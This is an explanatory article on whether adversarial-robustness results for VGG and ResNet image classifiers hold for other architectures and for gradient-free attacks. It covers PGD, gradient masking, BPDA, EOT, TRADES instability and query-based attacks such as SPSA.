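# Whether adversarial robustness results on VGG and ResNet hold for other network families and for gradient-free attacks

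## What a robustness result says, and two ways it may fail to generalise

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers have studied this weakness in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences, but few have lasted. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing a defence were soon found to have a wrong or incomplete evaluation.

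A typical robustness result is that a network trained with a certain method still labels half of the test images correctly under attack. The evidence usually comes from one or two VGG or ResNet networks, one or two datasets of very small images, and a few gradient-based attacks. The result may not hold for networks of other designs, or for attacks that use no gradients or are designed to defeat that particular defence.

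### Threat models and budgets

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what they know and how much they may change the image. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If changes to the image are unlimited, for example, an attacker can replace a cat with a dog. Most research on defences assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights.

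The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on how one measures distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual ℓ∞ budget on the CIFAR-10 collection is 8/255, about 3% of the range of a pixel value, and the attacker may change every value by that much. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a common budget is 0.5, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Robustness under one limit doesn't guarantee robustness under the other, because the two limits allow different pictures. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, far outside the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget also allows an attacker to shift a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

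Both norms stand in for the set of pictures that look the same to a person, which is what matters, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Nobody can define that set mathematically, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limits of either norm.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the attacks the evaluator tried.

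### The standard attack and the standard defence

To train a network, one computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, and adjusts the weights to bring it down. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

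xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function reduces the gradient to a direction, up or down, for each pixel value. Π then clips the result so that no pixel value is more than ε from its value in the original picture. The attack increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and projects back onto the ℓ2 ball, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original picture.

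Mądry and colleagues also turned PGD into a defence. Adversarial training seeks the weights that do best against the worst permitted change δ:

minimise over θ: E[ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, the outer minimum is the trainer's, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates the solution at each training step, and the network learns from the altered pictures instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10 the team ran seven PGD steps for every weight update, so training took several times as much computation as ordinary training.

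### The network families

Image networks differ mainly in how they pass information between parts of a picture. The plainest design is VGG, a stack of convolutions introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). A convolution slides a small filter, here 3×3 pixels, across the picture and applies the same weights everywhere. Each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so the network combines information from distant parts of the picture only in its deeper layers. The published versions have 11 to 19 weight layers.

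*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that adding layers to a plain stack of this kind can increase its error. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain network with 34 layers had an error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for one with 18. The paper's residual network, or ResNet, adds skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the output, so that y = F(x) + x. The block has to learn only the correction F, and can shrink F to zero if no correction is needed. With skip connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%. Skip connections also matter for gradient attacks, which depend on gradients reaching the pixels. The derivative of y is the derivative of F plus the identity, so gradients have a direct path back towards the pixels.

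In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) kept ResNet's skip connections but made the network shallower and wider. Their 16-layer wide network matched the accuracy of a thin network with a thousand layers. WRN-28-10 is their name for a WideResNet with 28 convolutional layers and ten times the original width.

The vision transformer uses self-attention instead of a stack of convolutions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into patches, turned each patch into a vector and combined the vectors by self-attention, in which each patch takes a weighted average over all the patches. The network computes these weights from the content of each picture. A convolution has fixed weights and covers a small neighbourhood, whereas attention spans the whole picture from the first layer. But the transformer has to learn from data much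 of what is built into a convolution, such as the fact that adjacent pixels belong together. Transformers trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. When pre-trained on 14 to 300 million pictures, they matched or beat the ResNets.

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network that also uses no attention. The network arranges the picture as a table with one row per patch and one column per feature, then alternates two small ordinary networks, one mixing values down the columns and the other along the rows. Like attention, this combines information from the whole picture, but the mixing weights stay fixed after training, as they do in a convolution.

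State space models treat the patches as a sequence and carry a running summary, the hidden state h, from one patch to the next:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

*Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that computes B and C from the picture and scans the sequence of patches both forwards and backwards, so that patches at either end can influence each other. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of patches, while that of attention grows with the square of that number.

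Gradients flow back to the pixels by a different route in each of these designs, which is reason enough to doubt that an attack tuned on one works equally well on the others.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels. Both come from 2009 work by Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. They differ in the number of classes, ten in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100, but are otherwise much alike, so a result that holds on both is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

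Limits on computation explain much of the CIFAR datasets' popularity. At its usual size of 224×224 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR picture, and adversarial training multiplies the computation needed. *ExGrad* (2026), a proposal for better adversarial training, used ten PGD steps per update on the CIFAR datasets but only two on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The rest is habit, since earlier work reported CIFAR-10 scores at ε = 8/255 and a new method needs a score at the same setting for comparison. Similar pressures affect the choice of network. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) ran every experiment on VGG-16 and gave limited computing resources as the reason for not using the larger networks of earlier studies.

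Three other papers also depend largely on a few convolutional networks. The main network in *ExGrad* is a small WideResNet, WRN-28-4. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) covers three image datasets, but its networks are two small convolutional ones and a ResNet-18. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) computes all its attacks on a single VGG16 with CIFAR-10 images, and lists both choices among the limits on how far its findings generalise.

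### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change, so evaluators run attacks and measure the share of pictures that the network still labels correctly. This share can be higher than the true value but never lower, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, while a failed attack may have missed one.

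Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalise the contrast with ordinary testing in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, neither too high nor too low on average, while the loss under a particular attack can only underestimate the adversarial risk, which makes the model look more robust than it is. They call the difference between the true and measured adversarial risk the model's obscurity to that attack.

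Suppose a network labels 100 pictures correctly before any attack. It still labels 55 of them correctly under attack A and 58 under attack B, but only 49 in both cases.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| A fails | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

B is the weaker attack, yet it breaks six pictures that A could not. An evaluator who reports only the score under the stronger attack gives 55%, but the two attacks together show that the true figure is at most 49%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting picture by picture, with a picture surviving only if every attack on it fails. Given only the two separate scores, the number of surviving pictures could be anywhere from 13, if A and B broke entirely different pictures, to 55, if B broke only pictures that A also broke. Because the combined score depends on this overlap, attacks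 that work in different ways are more useful than several versions of the same attack. The true figure could still be anywhere from 0 to 49%.

In practice the bound can vary widely between attacks on the same weights. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. It was 86.0% under a transfer attack, which used adversarial examples computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network.

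Attacks fail for more than one reason. Xia and colleagues note that PGD maximises the loss, which is a proxy for misclassification. The loss can rise steeply while the network still predicts the correct label, because the confidence that label loses is spread over several wrong ones and none overtakes it. They found this on an adversarially trained VGG-16, where some failed attempts raised the loss as much as successful ones. A search can also stall, most severely under gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

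### From tested networks to others, from tried attacks to all

A general claim based on a published score assumes that the measured robustness extends to networks the researchers did not test and to every attack the threat model permits, including those they did not try.

Generalising to untested networks carries different risks from generalising to untested attacks. An untested network may be more or less robust than the tested ones, and testing a larger and more varied sample improves the guess about it. If an image counts as robust only when every attack on it fails, adding an attack can only lower the robustness score or leave it unchanged. A new attack may succeed even after many others have failed.

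Mądry and colleagues offered a reason to generalise from PGD to other attacks. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final loss values for each image clustered closely together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. But their experiments used convolutional networks, a small one for handwritten digits and ResNets for CIFAR-10. Trusting PGD on a transformer because of this evidence therefore assumes that the findings carry over to other network families.

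Measured robustness depends on the attack, which makes models hard to compare. Carlini and colleagues warn that the best attack on one model may perform much worse on another. If a transformer outscores a ResNet under the same attack, the transformer may be more robust, or the attack may be worse at finding the adversarial examples that exist for it.

### What might carry over: the score, the ranking or the gain

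A robustness result can generalise in three ways. The absolute score may carry over, so that a network from another family also classifies about 50% of pictures correctly under attack. The ranking of training methods may carry over, so that the method that came first still does. Or the gain from one method may carry over, so that it still adds, say, four points to a baseline's score.

The absolute score is the most fragile of these. Under the hardest attack in the comparison that *ExGrad* reports, WRN-28-4 with standard adversarial training scores 49.1% on CIFAR-10 and 24.4% on CIFAR-100, while the larger WRN-34-10 scores 51.8% on CIFAR-10. The scores vary this much within one network family and across two closely related datasets.

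When the network family or attack changes, a method may keep its gain over the baseline but lose its rank among other methods, or the reverse. In an invented example, the baseline scores 48% on a ResNet, method P 52% and method Q 51%. On a transformer, the baseline scores 40%, P 42% and Q 43%. Both methods still help, but Q now beats P because P's gain has fallen from four points to two while Q's has stayed at three. Someone relying on the ResNet results would be right that P helps on the transformer but wrong to choose it over Q.

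Changing the attack can have similar effects. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes scores for two published defences on the same architecture, WRN-28-10. Under a gradient attack with the usual cross-entropy loss, adversarial weight perturbation scores 63.18% and HYDRA 59.53%. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that needs no tuning, they score 60.04% and 57.14%. Adversarial weight perturbation still leads, but by 2.90 points instead of 3.65.

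The lead shrank because a gain is the difference between two upper bounds, which is not a bound in either direction. The difference is accurate only if the attacks miss about as much on both networks. A method that happens to make gradients less useful to the attacker breaks that condition, and its apparent gain can be very large. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a randomised ensemble of networks that scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

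## Why gradient attacks can fail on a fragile network

PGD may miss an adversarial example within the budget if the gradient is zero, misleading or different at every step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish two causes of this gradient masking, both of which can be unintentional. Some networks learn unhelpful gradients during training. In other cases, the design of a defence makes gradient masking unavoidable, which they call obfuscated gradients.

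### Confidence and the cross-entropy gradient

The last layer of a classifier gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

PGD normally uses the same loss as training does, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To find the gradient with respect to the picture, differentiate the two terms. The first gives −∇z_y. The second gives Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ, an average of the logits' gradients weighted by the probabilities. Adding them and collecting the terms in z_y gives

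∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

Since the probabilities sum to 1, 1 − p_y equals the total probability of the wrong classes, and the gradient simplifies to

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

Each term of the gradient points in a direction that raises the score of a wrong class i relative to the correct class, weighted by the probability of class i. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, every weight is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

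PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But networks usually run in 32-bit floating point, which cannot store a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵. Gradient values closer to zero than that underflow to zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, PGD does not change the corresponding pixels.

Suppose a three-class network gives a picture the logits (10, 8, 3), and the first class is correct. Multiplying every logit by 10 or 100 leaves the first one largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

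| Multiplier | Probability of class 2 | Probability of class 3 | Cross-entropy gradient for the three logits, in 32 bits | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.0008 | (−0.120, 0.119, 0.0008) | −0.29 |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁻³¹ | (0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 4.0 × 10⁻³¹) | −0.29 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | (0, 0, 0) | −0.29 |

Rounding already damages the gradient at a multiplier of 10. The probability of the correct class, p_y, is two billionths below 1, so it rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and p_y − 1 becomes exactly zero. The attack then loses the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit, and at a multiplier of 100 it loses the whole gradient.

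The last column shows the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to avoid this problem:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3) = −2/7, about −0.29, and multiplying all the logits by the same factor does not change it. The loss contains no exponentials and is positive only when the network mislabels the picture.

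Croce and Hein showed the effect of scale on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a defence called neural level sets. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* reports results for a ResNet-18 with this defence: 79.1% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy loss, 45.1% under the DLR loss and 39.8% under AutoAttack. For 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that the paper lists at the usual ℓ∞ budget, however, the cross-entropy result is within 3.5 points of AutoAttack's. One of the 13 is also a ResNet-18, with a gap of 2.5 points, so the training method can matter far more than the architecture.

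The same paper proposes rescaling the logits at each step of the attack. A multiplier that is too large makes the wrong-class probabilities vanish, and one that is too small shrinks the whole gradient, so the paper derives the best value in between from the current logits. On its most robust CIFAR-10 model, 100 steps with this loss reduced accuracy to 65.95%, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 steps.

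Anything that drives the logits far apart can mask gradients in this way. Defensive distillation, an early defence, does so by training the network until its last layer saturates. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the defence's original evaluation and got 95% robust accuracy. When they computed the attack's loss from the logits instead of the softmax outputs, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

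### Ballot readers that mask gradients without a defence

An easy task can have the same effect as a defence. Machines that count paper ballots in the United States must decide whether each bubble is blank or filled. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six ordinary classifiers to do this from 40×50-pixel greyscale pictures: a linear support vector machine, a network of three convolutional layers called SimpleCNN, VGG-16, ResNet-20, and two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins. One training set held only clearly blank or filled bubbles, and a second added about 424,000 artificial borderline marks. The five neural networks labelled at least 99.9% of clear bubbles correctly.

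The team ran 20 steps of PGD from 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles, at a budget of about 8/255, and checked whether the gradient was exactly zero. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, it was zero at the first step on all 1,000 pictures. For SimpleCNN, it was zero on every filled bubble but no blank ones, and for the support vector machine it was never zero. Adding borderline marks to the training set cut the number of pictures with a zero gradient from 1,000 to 179 for ResNet-20, but only from 500 to 498 for SimpleCNN.

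Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to the last layer. For one filled mark, ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, giving the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and a wrong-class probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. A 32-bit number can still hold 3 × 10⁻⁴³ at reduced precision, so the team's explanation for the first mark applies only if the hardware or software sets such tiny numbers to zero. The team also blames TensorFloat-32, a shorter number format that the PyTorch library uses by default for convolutions on Nvidia chips. This format is less precise but covers the same range as the 32-bit format, and the team did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which would have helped to separate the causes.

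The team fixed the attack by changing its loss. The DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, which a two-class network does not have, so they kept only the numerator, the difference between the two logits. They then ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with each loss. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for the networks trained on data that included borderline marks.

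| Network | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | cross-entropy | 100 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| | modified DLR | 100 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| | modified DLR | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| | modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | cross-entropy | 100 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
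| | modified DLR | 100 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Twins | cross-entropy | 24.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | modified DLR | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole picture, so the true accuracy in the last column is zero for every network. Under cross-entropy, VGG-16's accuracy appears to recover from 0 to 45.3% as the budget grows, and ResNet-20 looks much safer at 16/255 than at 4/255. At 16/255, ResNet-20 ranks first among the six classifiers under cross-entropy but joint last under the modified loss.

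With only two classes, these gaps measure numerical error almost directly. The cross-entropy gradient is then the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a positive probability. In exact arithmetic, both losses would therefore give gradients with the same signs, and PGD would take the same steps.

The two transformers mask their gradients much less here than the convolutional networks do. This is weak evidence of a difference between network families, because it comes from one trained copy of each design per dataset, on a task that encourages extreme confidence. But the results do establish that VGG-16 and ResNet-20 can mask their gradients after ordinary training.

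### Parts without a useful derivative, and BPDA

Some networks contain steps that block gradients. The simplest is rounding, whose output stays flat and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) lists rounding as a source of gradient masking in quantised networks, which store their values at a few fixed levels. JPEG compression before the classifier also blocks gradients, as do the all-or-nothing units of spiking networks, where researchers substitute smooth "surrogate" gradients.

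Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard repair, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a layer f without a useful derivative, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a smooth function g whose output is close to that of f.
2. Run the picture through the real network, including f, and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards from the loss to the pixels, using the derivative of g in place of that of f.
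4. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient, and repeat from the new picture.

Many defences clean up a picture before classifying it, and the cleaned picture is almost the same as the original. The attacker can therefore replace the cleaning step with g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1, when computing gradients. These gradients are only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real cleaning step. When Athalye and colleagues used g in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and useless on another.

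Their results on thermometer encoding show how much the repair can matter. This defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 under an attack its designers had built for it. BPDA, which replaced each jump with a gradual ramp, reduced the score to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training scored alone. The issue still arises with new architectures, such as the network with a partly discrete step proposed in 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which introduced that network, evaluates it both with gradients from a smooth substitute and with Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack.

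Long chains of computation cause a related failure even when every step is differentiable. The gradient through a chain is a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend, for example, cleans each picture by rebuilding it pixel by pixel with a generative model before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and described an attack on the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues bypassed the chain with BPDA and reduced this to 9%. An attacker can also reparameterise by writing the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the cleaning step.

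### Randomness, and averaging over it

A network may also make random choices each time it runs, such as resizing the picture or switching off some of its units. The gradient from one run describes a network that the attacker will probably never meet again. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) replaces it with an average:

1. Draw k settings of the random choices.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture for each setting.
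3. Average the k gradients and take a step.
4. Draw new settings and repeat.

The method works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients: ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], where t is the random transformation. Sampling k transformations per step takes k times as much computation as sampling one.

Averaging the gradient over a small number of random draws, k, can be enough. Stochastic activation pruning switches off units at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten draws, fixed a numerical instability, and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. They also attacked an ImageNet defence that randomly resizes and pads the picture. Its designers' strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy, and they had called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". EOT reduced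 accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

### Jagged loss surfaces and TRADES

A gradient that exists everywhere can still be of little use to an attacker if it changes direction over distances shorter than the attacker's step. Some designs produce this kind of jagged loss surface directly, such as k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. Boytsov and colleagues found gradient masking with a fully differentiable front end. Adversarial training can also produce a jagged surface, even though its purpose is to remove adversarial examples.

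TRADES is a common form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability:

minimise over θ: E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the class probabilities for the altered picture differ from those for the original, and β sets the weight of that term. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks this way on CIFAR-100. Two of their runs differed only in the random seed. The first scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while the second scored 28.7% and 10.4%. Choosing the network with the higher PGD score would therefore have meant choosing the one with about half the accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone accounted for most of the second run's drop, lowering its accuracy to 12.2%.

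Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Instability was worse with smaller batches and higher learning rates. At β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 and none with batches of 512. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, only one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at the higher values. The usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training did not prevent instability at β = 1, where three runs averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

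The risk that a gradient attack fails on a fragile network depends heavily on the settings. For the published TRADES network in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors*, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, accuracy is only about two points lower under AutoAttack than under cross-entropy PGD. Li and colleagues used only ResNet-18, so their percentages may not hold for other architectures.

The proposed explanation starts from the second term of the loss, the divergence. The attack used in training is meant to increase this term, and the weight updates are meant to reduce it. The term can shrink because the network becomes stable, or because it becomes so irregular around each picture that the attack fails. In unstable runs, the gradient of the divergence term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. In some epochs, the network classified the attacked training pictures more accurately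 than the clean ones.

To detect the change, the team used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x₀, g⟩

Here x₀ is the original picture, xₖ the attacked one and g the gradient at xₖ. The first term is the largest increase in loss the budget would allow if the loss were linear with gradient g, and the second is the increase the attack's actual change would produce under the same assumption. A value near zero means the attack has converged, while a high value means it stopped when it could still have raised the loss considerably. When FOSC passed a threshold, the team added random noise to the pictures in the first ten batches of the next epoch. In the seeds that had gone wrong, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the level of the regular runs.

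### Warning signs

Most tests for masking look for a result that a competent attack could not produce. Athalye and colleagues list the first five signs below, and Pintor and colleagues automate the checks in the last row.

| Sign | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows | If it rises, the attack missed examples, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does; a level curve is only suspicious | The size of the error; a falling curve can be too high throughout |
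| Some pictures survive an unlimited budget | The attack fails on them, since it could have replaced the whole picture | Whether it also fails at 8/255 |
| One step beats many | The longer search is stuck or badly tuned | Whether the network or the attack's settings are to blame |
| An attack without the network's gradients beats one that has them | The gradient attack misses adversarial examples that exist | Nothing follows if the sign is absent, as both attacks may be weak |
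| Random changes succeed where PGD fails | The gradient attack is failing near that picture | Absence means little, because random search rarely finds adversarial examples |
| The gradient is exactly zero, or the loss jumps between nearly identical pictures | A likely cause, which points to a repair | Gradients can be smooth, non-zero and still misleading |

For the last row, Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and raise a flag if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. They also check for ordinary mistakes that look like masking, such as stopping the search while the loss is still improving, or returning the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network. They found the second mistake in the PGD code of four popular software libraries.

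A flagged model's published score may still be roughly right. The team tested six recent robust models with an unlimited budget, and the attack failed on at least two of ten pictures for every model. For one of them, a WideResNet trained with extra unlabelled data, it failed on three or four pictures, depending on the loss. At the normal budget, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors* gives that model scores of 61.6% under cross-entropy and 59.5% under AutoAttack, a modest gap.

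The result is harder to interpret when a gradient-free attack does no better than a gradient attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from small random changes to the image. SPSA did worse than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that these models do not mask their gradients. But SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples for each estimate, and an attack that weak might well do worse than PGD even on a network with some masking.

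A check can also be impossible to fail. One check in *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, requires that the attack's loss never fall as the budget grows. All 50 combinations of model variant and random seed passed, but the loss curve used in this check carries forward the best result from smaller budgets, so it cannot fall. The study also recorded separate attacks at each budget, and their loss did not rise steadily in 5 of 40 distinct cases.

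## What gradient-free and transfer attacks can detect

A gradient-free attack searches for adversarial examples using only a network's outputs. In each query, the attacker submits a picture and uses the output to choose the next one. Score-based attacks read the score of every class, while decision-based attacks read only the predicted class. Neither kind uses the network's own gradients, so both can find adversarial examples that PGD misses because of gradient masking. But they need far more computation than PGD, and the amount grows with the size of the picture. Some papers also report random noise as an attack, but it is a weaker test because it doesn't use the outputs to guide the search.

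### Estimating a gradient from queries

The simplest score-based method is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. Each pixel value takes two queries, and a CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries. PGD gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

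| | CIFAR, 32×32 | ImageNet, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Queries for one full gradient | 6,144 | 301,056 |
| Queries for 20 attack steps | 122,880 | 6,021,120 |
| Full gradients in 10,000 queries | 1.63 | 0.03 |

Researchers commonly limit gradient-free attacks to 10,000 queries per picture. Estimating one full gradient on ImageNet takes about 30 times as many, so the same limit makes the attack a much weaker test on large pictures than on small ones. A defence that looks stronger on ImageNet under such an attack may look that way because the pictures are larger.

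Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method from 1992, changes all the pixel values at once. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack on the margin m, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest wrong logit. The margin is negative once the network makes a mistake. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw n random vectors v, each with one entry of +1 or −1 per pixel value.
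2. For each v, compute g = v · ( m(x + δv) − m(x − δv) ) / 2δ.
3. Average the n results and move the picture a small step in the opposite direction.
4. Clip the picture to the budget and repeat.

Each vector takes two queries, however large the picture is. For a small δ, the fraction in step 2 is the sum of all the slopes, each with a random sign. Multiplying by entry j of v restores the correct sign of slope j but leaves the other signs random, so the other slopes cancel out on average. They cancel slowly, and for a picture with d pixel values, the average over n vectors has an expected squared error of (d − 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient. With n = 8,192, that factor is 0.37 for a CIFAR picture and 18.4 for a 224×224 one. Even the noisier estimate points downhill on average, so the attack can still make progress over many steps.

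Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of too small an n by attacking an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 on 100 images, with a budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. They also ran zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time.

| Estimates per step | Accuracy left by SPSA | Accuracy left by ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
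| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

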